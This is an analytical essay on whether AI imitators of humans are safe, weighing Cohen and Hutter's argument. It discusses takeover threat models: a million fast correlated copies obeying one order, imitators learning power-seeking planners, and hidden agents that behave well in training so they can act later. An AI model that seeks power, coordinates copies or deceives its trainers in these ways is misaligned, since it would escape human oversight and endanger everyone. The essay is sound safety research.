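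So the argument assumes that p is tiny and that the imitation is accurate where it matters. Taylor's theorem gives no value for p, because it only compares the agent with the human. Cohen and Hutter add evidence about p, which would support the safety case for quantilizers as well as imitators. If p is one in ten billion, even a 0.001-quantilizer's probability of causing extinction is at most one in ten million.

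More than a hundred billion people have lived, and none has gained total control of humanity. If we count each life as a trial, the 95% upper limit on the chance of this happening is about three in a hundred billion per lifetime. But nearly all of those people had no means of controlling humanity, so their record tells us very little about what people would do if they had the means. If only sixty people have ever had a realistic chance of total control, the 95% upper limit on how often such people succeed is about 5%.

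We can learn even less about extinction from the historical record, because nobody would be alive to study a history in which it had happened. The second step of the argument therefore depends on what we know about people's motives. A person who chose extinction would be choosing death for themselves, their family and their friends, and hardly anyone wants that. This seems a solid enough reason to expect that people would not cause extinction, although nobody has ever been in a position to test it.

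The argument also leaves out other routes to extinction. Cohen and Hutter consider only an imitator that first makes everyone defenseless. But a virologist who lets an engineered virus escape, or a general who misreads a radar screen, can do enormous damage without controlling humanity, and an exact imitator of either would be just as likely to make the same mistake.

### Ordinary speed, numbers and power

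Grilo (2024) shared Cohen and Hutter's preprint on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader called Matthew agreed with the title but found the reasoning weak. Matthew commented that the obvious reason nobody has gained total control is that nobody has been able to. People have never had the chance to turn it down, so we have no data on how many would. Matthew was sure that some people with near-total power would subjugate everyone else.

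An imitator can match the human in every situation and still do far more harm if it meets dangerous situations more often. Suppose one person in a thousand would abuse near-total power, and one in ten billion ever gets it. A given person then has a one-in-ten-trillion chance of both getting it and abusing it. An imitator that copies people exactly but has a 1% chance of getting such power has a one-in-100,000 chance of abusing it, which is a hundred million times higher.

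Cohen and colleagues proved a theorem on unlikely events for the asking imitator, but it doesn't avoid this problem. The theorem compares the program with a demonstrator who acts the whole time in its place. No person can act at a hundred times human speed, so for a program that runs that fast the demonstrator is hypothetical, and the history of real people is only indirect evidence about how such a demonstrator would act.

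Matthew's objection weakens the first step of the argument more than the second, because people can abuse power without causing extinction. A permanent dictatorship would leave people alive, but it would still be a catastrophe, and any calculation of expected harm would have to include it.

The reply on the forum was that imitators would not be in this position. There would be many of them, none would gain near-total power overnight, and new technology usually spreads through the economy. A good imitator would also share the human tendency to care less about additional money once it has plenty. Someone who received $10 million would probably invest it in ordinary funds rather than take big risks in the hope of reaching $10 trillion. Matthew accepted that people avoid such risks, but thought at least a tenth would take the $10 trillion without broad consent if they could.

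Matthew also agreed that a world of many imitators would limit what any one of them could do. But in that case imitators are safe because they are weak, and there are many ways to make an AI safe by keeping it weak. Matthew thought it unsound to rely on weakness in the long run.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) supports the expectation that imitators would be weak, since it finds no reason to believe that pure imitation would produce abilities beyond those of the people imitated. But imitators with only human abilities could still be powerful. The forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* suggested running them much faster than people and in very large numbers, perhaps enough to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. Imitators that could police the whole world would have a kind of power that no human has held. I think the central difficulty with the proposal is that we can infer less about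 imitators from human history as they become more powerful.

One commenter on the post argued that people are reasonably harmless only while they have little power over others, and expected a group of fast imitators to become a clique hostile to real humans. Another pointed out that an imitator would have to make plans in which it can copy itself, think faster with more computing power and never get a hug, none of which its training covers. *3. Uploading* makes a similar case about uploads, which are detailed computer simulations of particular people, arguing that power corrupts, so even the best people can't be trusted with superhuman abilities.

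The scheme's proposer answered that operators would still control the incentives. If people can do the tasks and everyone is fairly happy, an imitator would have to be very unlike a human to organize a rebellion. This argument is plausible for imitators doing office work under supervision, but less so for imitators that supervise everyone else.

Copying people of good character would help, but a language model learns from every type of person in its training text. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that we should expect such a model to also absorb malicious behavior and goals such as self-preservation and power-seeking. The prompt affects which kind of person the model imitates, but imitating that person may bring in goals that nobody asked for.

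### A million copies

*How large of an army could you make*, an older estimate, considers a human-level AI trained in 2050. The computers used for training could then run around a million copies, each at 100 times human speed. (This assumes 10^17 operations per second of thought. With another writer's figure of 10^14, there could be a thousand times as many.)

A million such copies would do a hundred million years of thinking in a year, equal to 2.5 million forty-year careers. If the limit of three in a hundred billion applied to each career, the limit for all the copies together would be about one in 13,000 per year. That is low but not negligible for a risk of extinction, and the calculation relies on the human record in circumstances that the record doesn't cover.

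If harms add up, a million exact imitators have the same expected harm as a million people doing the same work. This is true whether they err separately or together, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. For example, if each imitator has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something harmful on a given day, an average of one imitator per day will do so in either case.

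| On a given day | Copies that err independently | Copies that all act alike |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of harmful acts | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 1,000 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | One in a million |
| Chance of more than 1,000 | Practically zero | One in a million |

When each harmful act does the same damage regardless of the others, correlation between copies makes the total damage more variable but doesn't change its expected value. Correlation raises the expected damage when many harmful acts at once do more damage than the same number spread over time. For example, suppose society can cope with 1,000 harmful acts in a day but collapses if there are more. Independent copies would practically never cause a collapse, while copies that act alike would have about a 0.4% chance of causing one within ten years.

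Correlation can also lower the expected harm. If a single act can do all the damage, independent copies cause the disaster on 63% of days, while copies that act alike cause it on one day in a million. Correlated errors are therefore less dangerous than independent ones if any one copy could cause extinction by itself, but more dangerous if a takeover requires thousands of copies to cooperate.

Humans trying to seize power have generally needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, some of whom may refuse. A million copies of one person, all given the same order, might all obey it. No human has gained total control, perhaps partly because other humans resisted, and this protection is weaker when the helpers are copies.

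Exact imitation by each copy is therefore not exact imitation by the group. If a million people act independently, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing the harmful thing, the chance that they all do it is 1 in 10^6,000,000. For copies that act alike, it is one in a million. The density ratio on that joint outcome is enormous, although each copy's own density ratio is 1. (Real people also panic or follow orders together, so the fair comparison is with an actual crowd, whose members are not fully independent.)

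This weakens the forum reply about many imitators. Imitators of different people, run by different firms, might well restrain each other, but a million copies of one model may behave more like a single agent. Giving each copy its own random numbers makes their choices less alike, but a flaw in the shared model, or one message that reaches all of them, could still make them fail together.

### Could an imitator learn the wrong kind of planning?

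The second premise is that the imitation is accurate where it matters. Cohen and Hutter are surely right that an imitator in the middle of taking over the world would not look human, but the danger is harder to spot beforehand. Suppose an imitator matches a person exactly, except for a one-in-a-million chance of starting a takeover. The total variation distance between them is then at most one in a million, and the best possible tester, shown one course of action, would identify its source correctly at most 50.00005% of the time. An imitator can therefore be accurate on average and still, on rare occasions, do something terrible, so the argument needs some reason to expect that the imitator won't make errors of this kind.

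Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, gave a reason to worry that imitators might cause extinction. Human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible program that favors simple explanations should learn something like a planner. It probably won't learn exactly the right one. If the person plans only a limited time ahead, or wants only a limited amount of anything, the program might learn a planner without those limits. Gaining power could help such a planner achieve almost any goal. Krueger was quite unsure how much this matters, and acknowledged that mistakes in imitation may be relatively harmless.

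In Cohen and Hutter's version of the objection, doing something optimally is often a simpler idea than doing it as a human would. They answer that no human behavior looks optimal in the relevant sense. Even people who spend hours on the wording of a paper, or who make ever smaller chips, haven't first taken over the world to make sure they succeed. A program capable of seizing control should also be able to notice that humans don't act optimally in this sense.

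A rough calculation supports this reply. Suppose the optimal planner takes 20 fewer bits to describe than the human does, which makes its prior probability about a million times higher. It loses one bit of this advantage each time it assigns a recorded decision half the probability that an accurate model of the human does. Twenty such decisions cancel the whole advantage, and people make them constantly when they forget things, get bored or go home early.

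A model that acts like a human in most contexts and optimally in a few special ones could pass this test. Cohen and Hutter call such a model "curiously cumbersome" because it needs a model of the human as well as the exceptions. But cumbersome models can keep some weight, as the reward-seeking variants do in Cohen's proof about Solomonoff induction.

The two papers are compatible because a plain imitator seldom acts on that weight. If the variants have a millionth of the total weight, about one in a million copies that sample separately would switch to seeking reward, and the rest would presumably go on behaving like people.

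In the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, Krueger discussed an earlier form of the reply, that a predictor would immediately rule out dangerously powerful planners because the human never takes over the world. Krueger called this a very good argument but was unsure how decisive it was. A neural network might learn in jumps, discovering planning in general before it learns the limits on human planning, and it could be dangerous in between.

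Cohen and Hutter answer a similar worry by arguing that training selects explanations by how well they fit the data, so an advanced algorithm will probably make a small edit to an explanation if that improves the fit. This is a good answer for a fully trained imitator, and developers could deal with the danger during training by giving the program no power until training is over.

However, training can correct only the mistakes that affect predictions of recorded behavior. Someone who has never had the chance to rule a continent has no record of refusing. A planner that would accept may fit the data just as well if it otherwise has the person's ordinary habits. The fact that people haven't taken over the world is evidence against this planner only if it would have succeeded, or visibly tried, in their place. So both premises are weakest in the same situations, where we don't know what the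 person would do or whether the program would do the same.

Eliezer Yudkowsky raises two of the other five objections. He suggests that the parts of an imitator that direct its attention might seek power to improve its predictions, and that its ability to simulate human planning might start acting on its own. Paul Christiano suggests that an imitator might take seriously the idea that alien intelligences had produced its data, and Gwern Branwen suggests that it might continue a story about an AI takeover. Finally, Evan Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a hidden agent might imitate well during training so that it can act later. Cohen and Hutter find an implausible step in each objection, though they concede that part of their answer to the last depends on how the network is built.

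They want regulators to restrict AI systems that plan over the long term without burdening imitators with the same rules. The case for this exemption is strongest when the imitators' numbers, speed and powers stay close to those of the people they copy. It would not extend to a language model that developers have trained further with reinforcement learning, even if the model began as an imitator.
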